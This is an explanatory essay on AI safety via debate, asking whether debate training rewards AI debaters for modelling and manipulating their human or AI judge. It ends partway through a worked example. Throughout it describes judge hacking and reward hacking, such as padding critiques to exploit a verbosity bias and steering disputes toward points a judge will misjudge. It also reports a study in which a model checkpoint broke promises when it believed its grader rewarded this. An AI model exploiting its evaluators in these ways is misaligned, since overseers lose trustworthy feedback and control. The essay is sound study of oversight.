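# Does AI debate reduce the incentive for a system to model its human judge?

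## What it means for a debater to model its judge

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their trainers cannot easily answer. Two systems argue over an answer, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and the winner gains reward at the loser's expense. The judge can be a person, a weaker AI model or, in the simplest cases, a fixed program. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* because the usual practice, training a system to produce outputs that people rate highly, stops working once a task is too complicated for people to tell good outputs from bad. A judge who cannot check an answer unaided may still be able to tell which of two well-matched opponents has the better argument about it. In a shorter introduction for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (OpenAI, 2018), Amodei and Irving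 compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

A debater can improve by learning more about the question or by learning about its judge, such as which arguments the judge finds convincing, which errors the judge misses, and whether the judge likes long answers. Researchers disagree about how much debate encourages each kind of learning. The disagreement matters because some of them would rather powerful systems learned very little about people, since they see modelling people as close to manipulating them. But "modelling the judge" is vague, and two people who disagree about whether debate encourages it may mean different things by it.

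### The rules

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

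The judge also needs an instruction, and the one they suggest is to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of dispute, so the judge never sees a full list of points for and against each place. A debater who drops its line loses. If Alice answered "Bali" with "no, Hawaii", Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

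Unlike lawyers in a courtroom or students in a school debating contest, the debaters in this version are not assigned sides. Both may defend the same answer, and neither has to lie. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Many later experiments do assign sides, so one debater has to defend a falsehood.

The debaters' rewards have to be opposed. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, and the pair could settle on statements that sound consistent but are both false. Kovařík and Carey (2019) likewise warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that without zero-sum rewards, the debaters have a reason to collaborate at the expense of accuracy. Recent training experiments often use an asymmetric variant in which a proposer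 gives an answer and a critic attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained at Google DeepMind, in which an AI judge votes eight times on each debate. The proposer receives a reward equal to its share of the votes, r, and the critic receives 1 − r.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They illustrate it with a picture that only the debaters can see. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle whose centre, she says, is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, has to explain the green and calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob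 needs another lie. He has to make his story fit every neighbouring fact that Alice might bring up, which her true account already does.

Research on language models gives the claim some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own. However, the same models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side, so the more persuasive argument can be the lower-quality one. This evidence is also indirect at best, because a position that a model holds may be false.

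### How training uses the game

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In debate, the score comes from the verdict, so a debater receives the same reward whether it won because it was right or because the judge wasn't paying attention.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the score. Its persistent weakness is reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit systematic errors in the score and performs worse at the task itself. When the errors are those of a debate's judge, this is called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI systems that learn to exploit a human judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

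Experimenters test what the opponent contributes by removing it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) established consultancy as a comparison setting in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer before a judge, who can question it. Carro and colleagues use it as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. Experimenters usually assign the consultant its answer, whether right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider an open version, with no assigned answer, the cleaner baseline. An open consultant still lacks a critic, but its results no longer suffer from being forced to argue for a false answer. In training experiments, the counterpart is RLAIF with a single player, whose answer goes straight to the judge.

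The two debaters are normally a single network trained against itself. This technique, called self-play, is behind the strongest Go and chess programs. At DeepMind, one model plays both proposer and critic under different prompts, and the results of both roles adjust the same weights. Both sides start as beginners, and each side's task gets harder as the other improves. Self-play also keeps the sides evenly matched, which the central claim requires because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

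Such training aims at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the skill of catching lies because they no longer use it, and then face a liar who wins for a while. Real systems will also only come close to optimal play, and Irving and colleagues leave open whether debaters would still be honest under those conditions.

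Since the game exists to produce a training signal, most of it can vanish once the system goes into use. Irving and colleagues note that play can then stop as soon as the debaters have stated their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper of the same title, explain that they keep only the proposer's first response and throw out the rest. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. The critic may lie, and they would still count the protocol as working, so long as the proposer's first answer comes out correct and aligned. (Confusingly, "debate" is also a name for methods in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote to improve an answer. Those methods have no judge.)

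So in deployment, the judge's peculiarities matter only to the extent that they shape the proposer's opening answer. When the proposer and critic share weights, though, discarding the critic's turns still leaves whatever the critic learned about the judge in the network that writes the answers, even if the proposer's prompt seldom elicits it.

### Four things under one name

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's output grow substantially until the critic won on almost all prompts. They attributed this to the judge having a bias towards verbosity. It is easy to confuse four different statements about such a critic.

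One meaning is that the debater can predict the judge. For example, the critic could forecast, better than chance, that the longer critique will win. Language models presumably have some of this ability before any debate training, from reading how people react to arguments. The ability is harmless in itself, and an honest debater needs it to guess which step of a correct argument the judge will fail to follow.

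A different claim is that the training set-up rewards the critic for predicting the judge. Strictly speaking, this is all that an incentive to model the judge means. The claim is true if a critic that predicted the judge better would win more often, whatever the critic can currently do. A set-up can offer this reward before any debater receives it, and a debater may be able to predict its judge well even in a set-up that doesn't reward it for doing so.

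Another question is whether the critic has an explicit model of the judge, an internal representation on which its behaviour depends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make this distinction for graders, the automated processes that score a system's outputs. They point out that a system can act in ways that reliably bring high reward without representing reward at all. They reserve the term "reward-seeking" for a system that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

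They test this by changing a system's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They trained copies of a model on one of two sets of synthetic documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the second these preferences were swapped. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% of the time after the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. These experiments did not involve debate, but they show what evidence for an explicit model of the grader looks like, and that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend more heavily on such a model. A system may also model its grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite monitoring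 of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Manipulation means using knowledge of the judge to obtain a verdict that the facts do not support. Padding out a baseless critique until the judge gives way is manipulation, but choosing a familiar example for a lay judge is not, though it may draw on just as much knowledge of the judge. Kovařík and Carey imagine a debater finding a "bug" in a human judge, or using bribery or coercion, which require only that the judge believe the promise or threat. Most cases are more ordinary. Michael and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts in debates and consultancies between people and found that about a quarter involved a dishonest debater appealing to a judge's false intuition.

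A debater can manipulate its judge without an explicit model of that judge. For example, a critic's critiques might vary in length for reasons unconnected with the judge, with the longer ones winning slightly more often. Each round of training would then make long critiques slightly more likely, until the critic wrote at length about everything. The network would not need to represent the judge or the judge's preference for length. If someone replaced the judge and told the critic, a critic with an explicit model could adapt at once, while one with only a habit would keep padding until further training removed the habit. The verbosity that Kenton and colleagues saw fits either explanation, and they say they do not fully understand the mechanisms behind what their debaters learned. "Judge knowledge" therefore has to cover trained habits as well as explicit beliefs.

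### The value of judge knowledge

Of these four, the reward for predicting the judge is the one that a single number can express:

V = W(subject and judge) − W(subject only)

W is the best win rate a debater could achieve against a given opponent, using the knowledge named in the brackets. V, the value of judge knowledge, is the rise in that win rate when the debater adds knowledge of the judge to what it knows about the question. In a hypothetical case, if a debater who knew everything relevant about the question could win at most 60% of its debates, and one who also knew everything relevant about the judge could win 75%, V would be 15 percentage points. V is never negative, since a debater can always ignore what it knows about the judge. The debate literature has no settled measure of this kind, and V is only a device here for comparing very different cases.

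The definition includes the opponent because V may change with the opponent. A trick that works on the judge when nobody objects may fail against an opponent who points it out. In consultancy, which has no opponent, W is the rate at which the judge accepts the consultant's answer. Knowledge of the judge does seem to help the consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which language models persuaded people in one-on-one conversation, especially when the models had information about the person's background and beliefs.

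Holding the opponent fixed also avoids a problem in self-play, where win rates can hide learning. If both sides learn the judge's weaknesses at the same pace, their win rates may not change, just as if neither side were learning. Kenton and colleagues encountered the general form of this problem and pitted critics and proposers from different stages of training against each other to see which were still improving.

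V can be high even if debaters don't manipulate the judge, because it includes any gain an honest debater makes by using knowledge of the judge to explain things better. It can also be high before training has produced a debater that achieves this gain. W is a ceiling, and an experiment shows only how well a particular debater did, so most evidence about V is indirect.

### Two expectations

On one view, the opponent keeps V small. Suppose Alice finds a trick that works on the judge. Bob has the same weights, so he can probably recognise the trick, and he gains by exposing it, especially if the judge is told to punish misleading statements once they are exposed. Irving and colleagues apply this even to an attempt to take over the judge's mind through text. They would keep statements short, so that such an attempt needs many of them and Bob can win by pointing out what Alice is doing. Once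 tricks reliably lose, a debater can improve only by finding a better argument or a flaw that the other side missed, which requires studying the subject. It would then convince the judge by bringing out subtle points that are true. Debaters trained this way should learn about physics when the question is about physics, and the judge should matter to them about as much as an attentive reader matters to the author of a textbook.

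On the opposite view, adding an opponent changes little, because each debater is still rewarded only for winning the judge's vote, not for informing the judge. Truth affects the reward only through the judge's reactions. A debater who exposes a trick still has to persuade the judge, and if the judge has a blind spot that no explanation cures, both debaters do best by exploiting it. Irving and colleagues raise versions of this worry. They say that people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, and that optimal play would probably include strategies for influencing that bias, which could reduce or amplify it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They offer debate as a way to prevent it, but a critic rewarded by the same judge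 is also optimising against a fixed source of reward. Someone who holds this view expects debaters to learn whatever sways the judge, and to learn the subject only as far as the judge can tell the difference.

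## Transistor design, marketing and the origin of the claim

The idea that the subject a debater argues about determines how much it learns about people comes from a broader dispute over whether researchers should build powerful AI systems that know much about people at all. The dispute began with *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They use "human model" to mean what a system learns about people's values, approval and behavior. Such a model usually captures a procedure people use to evaluate things, such as approving something after a limited look, and the procedure's results can differ from what the same people would want on reflection. A debate judge reaches a verdict through a procedure of this kind.

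### The transit system

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, engineers want an artificial general intelligence to design the mass transit system for a new city. They run it in isolation on invented city data, then on more unusual data to test whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

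Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the system models people. If it knows about transport but little about people, a design that looks good is probably good, because the system had few other ways to make it look good. If it has also learned what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good about 95% of the time. If the system learns what inspectors like, and they now approve 60% of its bad designs, only 60% of approved designs are good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

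Kumar and Garrabrant say the engineers have lost an independent audit. They compare the situation to that of a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests. The student's score is still some evidence of how well they know the material, but that evidence weakens as the score rises.

Leaving human models out does not remove the problem entirely. Engineers who reject a flawed design fix the system and try again, so over many versions they select for designs that pass inspection, whether or not the designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this pressure because it acts only when someone inspects and repairs the system, whereas pressure inside the training process acts far more often. Debate puts the judge's verdict inside the training process, so they list it among the methods that have human modelling built in as usually formulated. They add that some technical results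 might carry over to a version in which an algorithm supplies the feedback.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other argument relevant to debate concerns mistakes in building the system. They write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space here means the range of systems that engineers might end up with when they aim for a particular one. A good psychological model of people helps a system predict which errors they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. If a bug gives engineers a slightly different system from the one they intended, they are safer if it knows little about them. As a toy example, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system whose objective has the wrong sign, so that it pursues the opposite of what its designers wanted. That would be much worse if the objective described human preferences than if it described puzzle solving.

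They did not present these arguments as decisive. It isn't obvious how to get useful work from a system that knows nothing about people, and they conceded that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

### From transistors to sales

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, commented under the post that he doubted anyone could make the approach work. He rejected most of the arguments but accepted the one about manipulation. He also pointed out that a system must contain some information about human preferences for its designs to satisfy them, so an audit could never be fully independent.

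Garrabrant answered that the post had probably failed to convey his real reason. He thought some reasoning about people was safe but very hard to separate from the dangerous kind. He suggested a cruder boundary that might be easier to police, under which the system could think about better transistors, scanning technology and quantum computers, but not about people or agency. Overseers might be able to confirm that even a system much stronger than themselves was staying within that boundary. The transistor example in the dispute comes from this proposal.

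Shah used the same example to defend human feedback. He agreed that developers should avoid giving systems strong incentives to learn manipulation, for instance by using AI mainly for science and manufacturing, and less for marketing and recommendation engines. But he saw no particular conflict between this and methods like debate or iterated amplification, since a developer can apply either method to any task. (In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with the help of copies of an AI system, the system trains to give the same answers unaided, and the cycle repeats with the improved system as the helper.)

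He supported this with a thought experiment. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, an early test of amplification, used automated procedures to break problems into parts. Shah asked whether the trained system had any incentive to manipulate those procedures and, if not, whether it would acquire one if a person took over and gave literally identical feedback. Training responds to the feedback a system receives, so identical feedback should produce an identical system. Garrabrant agreed that in practice nothing would change unless the system learned or worked out that it was dealing with a person. But he attributed this to the simplicity of the examples, which have little in common with how people work.

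Garrabrant also thought debate was much more "about" manipulation than amplification was. His analysis of amplification helps to explain why. Write X for the system and A(X) for a person working with copies of X. Each round of training moves the system towards the answers that the person gave with the old copies:

X(new) ≈ A(X(old))

Training adjusts only the left side. The old copies help to shape the person's answers, but this step does not reward them for steering the person towards answers that are easy to imitate. A process that searched directly for any X equal to A(X) would reward that, and Garrabrant suspected that many rounds of ordinary amplification might reintroduce a little of this incentive. He did not apply the analysis to debate, but debate differs in that a debater's reward is the verdict itself, so training directly rewards influencing the judge.

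He added that even amplification gives the system an incentive to predict a person on a wide range of questions, and he considered predicting a person very similar to manipulating one. He could change his mind if someone showed him that the system has no incentive to predict people in general, or that this incentive is far enough removed from an incentive to manipulate them.

Shah proposed a spectrum rather than making the first claim in full generality. At one end were the automated examples, where a system has almost nothing to learn about people, and at the other were sales and marketing, where people are the subject. He thought a system's place on the spectrum depended mainly on its task and on how its designers structured its reasoning. A system trained to make better transistors would primarily learn about transistors, even with a human in the loop, though it might instead learn to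 reason about them as people do. He also thought one could make a similar claim about debate.

The claim originates in this added remark, which Shah made tentatively. In the same comment he agreed that debate was a less obvious case than amplification. He could see the arguments that debate rewards manipulation, and found them neither obviously wrong nor obviously correct. He also granted that predicting people and manipulating them require many of the same skills. His remark about how humans think about transistors is compatible with a debater knowing a lot about its judge, because a debater who knows how people reason about transistors also knows where their reasoning goes wrong.

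### What oversight adds

Garrabrant and Shah agreed in early February 2021 to continue their discussion live, and they recorded the conversation on 28 February with Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality as facilitator. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah restated his view using a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. He said that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and less on where its feedback comes from.

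When Garrabrant called modelling people close to manipulating them, he mainly meant that an overseer looking inside the system would struggle to tell which of the two it was doing, though he also saw a risk that a system might slip from one into the other. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that was trying to manipulate its overseer from one that was trying to satisfy the overseer legitimately. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder as the intended behaviour comes closer to manipulation.

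Tyre had offered a related way to understand Garrabrant's position in his notes on the comment thread. In a domain without people, a system succeeds by mastering the domain, so tricking the judge would stand out and might be easier to notice. Debate weakens this advantage even when the question is about transistors, because a debater always has to communicate with its judge, and good communication shades gradually into manipulative persuasion.

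Garrabrant's most effective reply was that methods such as amplification require people to do more than supply answers. He imagined that people had an inborn skill for solving differential equations that they could not write down as code, and that nothing about the skill was specifically human. A system could learn it from them without learning about people. But amplification would also have people oversee the work, and how they did this would bring much of the richness of human thought into the training, even if the equations did not. He thought the point was clearer still for debate, where the debate itself serves as the oversight.

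Shah reformulated this as a distinction between two kinds of feedback. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people, as when a program is tested on whether it sorts a list. Feedback on process depends on how the system reached or argued for its answer, and nobody has a correct, human-independent standard for giving it, so a system trained on it will learn a lot about the people who give it. A debate verdict resembles feedback on a result in being only a win or a loss, but it also depends on how each debater argued, because the judge reaches it by reading the arguments.

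Shah noted that developers could run debate without process-level feedback. They could tell the people involved to write down only results, or replace those people with an automatic score if they had one. He conceded that this defeats the purpose of the method, and Garrabrant would not call it debate. Shah said it would then be "two-player zero-sum optimization", like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

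Shah guessed that process-level feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in sales or marketing. Neither figure is a measurement, and he said he had made up the number ten. If a physics task alone put 1 unit of information about people into a system and a sales task put in 1,000, process-level feedback at those rates would raise the first to 10 and the second to 1,010. It would add nearly the same amount to both. Garrabrant would then be right that oversight brings in human information whatever the task, and Shah would be right that the task accounts for most of the difference between the two systems.

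The totals don't show what the information is about. The nine units that the physics system gained concern how its overseers assess arguments about physics, so they may be more useful for deceiving those overseers than the sales system's thousand units, which concern customers. Garrabrant made a similar point about sales. He felt that process-level feedback brought a system somewhat closer to manipulation, even where it barely changed the amount of human information.

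Near the end of the conversation, Shah acknowledged that he had begun with a stronger claim and had not appreciated that process-level feedback requires more information about people. Asked later whether this had changed his priorities, he said he was a little more interested in systems that avoid human models, because process-level feedback might be introducing unnecessary risks, though he still wouldn't put resources into them.

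His main reason was that he saw little chance of success for a plan that involved very little human modelling. He guessed that amplification was, overall, more than a hundred times as likely to work. Going without process-level feedback is also risky, because a system's reasoning could take any form that gets results if nobody looks at it. He thought a science system without human models would be the safer choice when it was only somewhat more capable than people. A far more capable one frightened him more, because if it had its own goals it might seek resources and very quickly learn about the people in its way. A system under oversight would learn something about people, but he hoped the oversight would be good enough to stop it manipulating them.

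### Amount learned and debates won

Shah's claim is about what makes up most of a system's learning. But knowledge of the judge is valuable to the extent that it helps a debater win, and a small part of what a debater knows can decide a large share of its debates. Suppose a debater learns 990 facts about transistors and ten about its judge. In self-play, its opponent has learned the same 990 facts. If both use them equally well, those facts cannot explain why one side won. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever separates winning debates from losing ones, and in closely matched debates that could be one of the ten facts about the judge.

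However, facts about the judge cancel out in the same way. If the judge favours long answers and both debaters have learned to write them, length gives neither an advantage. If the judge had only a few simple weaknesses, the debaters would soon learn them all, and any further improvement would have to come from the subject. "Mostly about transistors" would then fairly describe a long training run, including what wins its later debates, although habits formed early might persist.

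A judge with many weaknesses, each tied to a particular part of the subject, is a harder case for Shah. People may have one false intuition about heat, another about current and another about what happens when a component gets smaller. As debaters master more of the subject, they also find more ways the judge can go wrong. There might then always be more to learn about the judge, and much of that knowledge would look like subject knowledge to an outside observer, because every trick would concern transistors.

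The transistor example also favours Shah's conclusion because engineers can build a transistor and measure it. If they can reward the system according to the measurements, they have little need for debate, which is meant for questions that are harder to settle. For instance, engineers might need to know this month whether a new transistor design will survive ten years in a hot engine. The judge's verdict would then depend on argument.

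Shah's spectrum therefore combines how much a question is about people with how closely the judge's verdict follows the facts, and the two can vary separately. Marketing questions are largely about people. Transistor questions are not, but the judge's verdict on them may follow the facts closely or poorly, depending on whether the judge can check the decisive point. Shah's thought experiment shows why the judge's accuracy matters. Replacing a program with a person changes nothing as long as the feedback stays identical. But once the person's verdicts differ systematically from the program's, a debater can learn to exploit the differences, whatever the question is about.

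Debate is supposed to keep those departures small by giving the judge less to check. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, described one debater as having a tree of arguments in its head while the other moves down the tree looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident about the whole tree after seeing a single path, provided the searcher would have found any flaw that existed. The judge only needs to get the last small step right, and a person checking a small enough step may behave much like a program. Under those conditions, Shah's claim carries over to debate quite well. But the judge's verdict on that last step still decides the reward, so a dishonest critic has a reason to look for a sound leaf that the judge will probably think is flawed, which requires knowledge of the judge.

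Subject knowledge can be even less useful when both debaters are wrong. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that it is then hard to pick a winner in a way that still improves the model in training, and that researchers have not explored this problem much. If two debaters defend different but equally mistaken predictions about a transistor, the facts favour neither, though one may still deserve to win for exposing a worse error. If the judge can't tell which error is worse, the reward goes to whoever is more persuasive.

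### Debaters that have already read about people

Present-day debaters are language models, which learn from an enormous quantity of human writing before their first debate. Much of the argument so far has assumed that a system learns about people from its task and its feedback. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. During the questions after the 2021 conversation, someone asked how to avoid human models when developers simply gather a huge amount of data, such as all the videos on YouTube, and train a network on it. Garrabrant suggested Go programs, and perhaps self-play in mathematics or physics. Shah had already said that learning general reasoning from people seemed much easier than the alternatives, so it would probably be the best approach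 in most cases.

Developers took that route, which removes the boundary Garrabrant wanted. An overseer can't confirm that a language model has never started thinking about people, and would instead have to confirm that the model isn't using what it knows about people against its judge. That is close to the distinction Garrabrant thought nobody could draw.

Prior training also changes what Shah's claim has to mean. If a debater already has extensive knowledge of people, how much it learns about them from a transistor task matters less than which parts of its knowledge the training teaches it to use. A network trained from scratch might need thousands of debates to learn that people trust a confident specialist. A language model's training data describes this many times, so a small adjustment may be enough to make the model act on it. The data also covers transistors, but on a question that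 no person has answered, the missing subject knowledge may be hard to acquire, while the model already has knowledge of how people respond to arguments. Prior training doesn't change how useful knowledge of the judge is, but it makes that knowledge easier to acquire, so debate training is more likely to bring it out early.

The task could still limit how much of this knowledge a debater uses. A model may know a lot about flattery but have no use for it when the judge checks a calculation. Shah's distinction between transistors and marketing still holds if it is read as a claim about which knowledge is useful to a debater.

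Evidence from ordinary training shows that the source of the feedback matters too. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says it is well documented that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward a model for misleading its evaluators. Højmark and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared o3 checkpoints, as the later one relied much more on its beliefs about what its grader wanted. Neither result involved an opponent who could expose a trick, so neither refutes Shah's claim about debate. Testing that claim requires training debaters on a subject near the transistor end of his spectrum. Shah later co-authored an experiment of this kind, with Gemini models and contest mathematics.

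Garrabrant thought, while allowing that he might be wrong, that amplification done properly should work almost as well on a physics problem if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the people. This suggests another test for debate, in which experimenters train debaters on transistor questions before one judge and then move them to another who is equally competent but makes different mistakes. If the debaters had mainly learned tricks that worked on the first judge, they should do worse against the same opponents after the move. If they kept winning, that would be weaker evidence that they had learned about transistors, because a language model might instead have learned enough about people to infer what the new judge wants.

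## Go and prime counting, where the judge only applies rules

Shah's claim is easiest to defend when the judge is a fixed set of rules. In the 2021 conversation he compared automatically scored debate to AlphaZero. Irving and colleagues had made a similar comparison in the original proposal, where they imagine asking AlphaZero for the best move in a game of Go. Only a player about as strong as AlphaZero could tell whether its suggestion is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with a countermove, and the two copies can play on until the game ends. Even a novice can then count the score and see who won. On this view AlphaZero is already a debate system, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. Its success gave Irving and colleagues confidence that debate could produce superhuman performance.

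The judge in Go is a scoring program that only applies the rules, so a player that knows Go has nothing more to learn about the judge. V, the value of judge knowledge, is therefore zero. A player may still win by learning its opponent's habits, but those aren't facts about the judge. V would rise above zero only if the scoring program had a bug, because a player that knew about the bug could win games it should have lost.

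Go is also convenient because two players can settle the question "who wins from this position?" by playing on. Most questions aren't like that, but some factual ones can be turned into a game with an equally simple judge.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues use the question of how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but counting all the primes takes far longer. For numbers up to 100 binary digits long, the best method they cite needs very roughly 2^50 steps, or about a quadrillion. A judge who can only add, subtract and test one number can still settle the question by watching a debate:

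1. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two half-counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again points to a part with a wrong count.
4. They repeat this until the range contains a single number, which Alice has in effect called prime or not prime. The judge tests it, and Alice loses if she was wrong.

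In a debate over how many primes there are from 1 to 16, Alice claims seven, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She says correctly that four of them are from 1 to 8, so she has to claim three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob picks the upper half. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 9 to 12. She claims one in 9 and 10 and one in 11 and 12, and Bob picks 9 and 10. She says that 9 is prime and 10 is not. Bob picks 9, the judge finds that it equals 3 × 3, and Alice loses. Four challenges were enough for 16 numbers, and 20 would be enough for about a million.

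If Alice had said six, she could have given a true count at every split and Bob would have had no winning challenge, so her best opening is to state the correct total.

The game heavily rewards knowledge of primes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that results of this kind need a critic who can tell which of Alice's smaller claims is false. Here, Bob must be able to count the primes in any range she names. If he guessed which half was wrong each time, his chance of tracing an error of one through 20 splits would be about one in a million. In some later debates about physics, the honest debater could not trace the dispute to a flaw. Knowledge of the judge doesn't help a debater in the prime game as long as the judge tests numbers correctly.

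The same halving works for any step-by-step computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a version in which Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob says whether the mistake comes before or after that point, and they keep halving until the dispute is over a single step. An honest Alice only has to run the computation once, and an honest Bob does about the same amount of work.

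Irving and colleagues noticed that if each step of a simulation includes some chance, a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes herself. Each step would look plausible, so a judge who checks one step would find nothing wrong, but the final result could be wildly improbable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this with a protocol in which Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If either of them picks at random, the result is random, whatever the other does.

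### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues generalise from these examples with a theorem about which problems debate can solve. In the theorem, the judge H is a fast procedure that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and picks a winner. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the length of the question, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, such as 2ⁿ.

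With no debaters, H can answer only the questions that it can solve by itself. If a single system supplies a proposed solution, H can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. With two debaters, Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob. Each extra turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply", which logicians write as ∃ and ∀:

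∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this form cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes counting primes, playing Go perfectly with a limit on turns, and simulating a deterministic physical process for an exponential number of steps. According to the theorem, every problem in this class has at least one fast judge before whom the right answer wins if both debaters play perfectly.

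In these examples, the problem comes first and the judge is chosen to fit it. The judge for Go applies the rules of capture and scoring, the judge for primes does arithmetic, and neither could do the other's job. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular person, with their own habits and beliefs, will be a good enough judge for a particular question. Irving and colleagues take it to indicate that there is some threshold of judging ability above which debate is limited in practice only by the debaters' own capacity. They say the question is whether people are above that threshold. They also acknowledge that the theory assumes judges are limited but make no errors, and that debaters have unlimited computing power.

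The formula still holds when the judge makes errors, because optimal play gives the answer implied by whichever H is judging. The debate then answers a question about the judge's beliefs instead of one about primes. If the judge thinks that 9 is prime, the winning answer for the numbers from 1 to 16 is seven, because this judge would call seven of them prime. If Alice gives the correct answer, six, Bob can lead the dispute to 9 and win.

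Brown-Cohen and colleagues give human judgement a larger role in the problem itself. In their model, both the judge and the debaters can consult human judgement. The judge asks real people, while the debaters predict what people would say, using what they learned from pretraining and self-play. In one example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a methodological flaw in a certain study. If the critic disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. Even an honest debater has to model its judges here, because the question is about their opinion. Subject knowledge and judge knowledge therefore can't be separated, and V has no clear meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when human judgement is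 wrong on some of the questions.

### A judge who is wrong 5% of the time

An example with invented numbers shows how much a few errors could matter. Suppose a debate about the primes from 1 to 20 can end with the judge checking any one of the 20 numbers. The judge has a 5% chance of being wrong about each number, independently of the others, and repeats the same mistake whenever that number comes up. Alice has to defend a count that is wrong by one. Bob is honest and knows everything about primes, but nothing about the judge.

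If Alice doesn't know which numbers the judge gets wrong either, her lie ends up at some number that the judge has a 5% chance of misjudging, so she has a 5% chance of winning.

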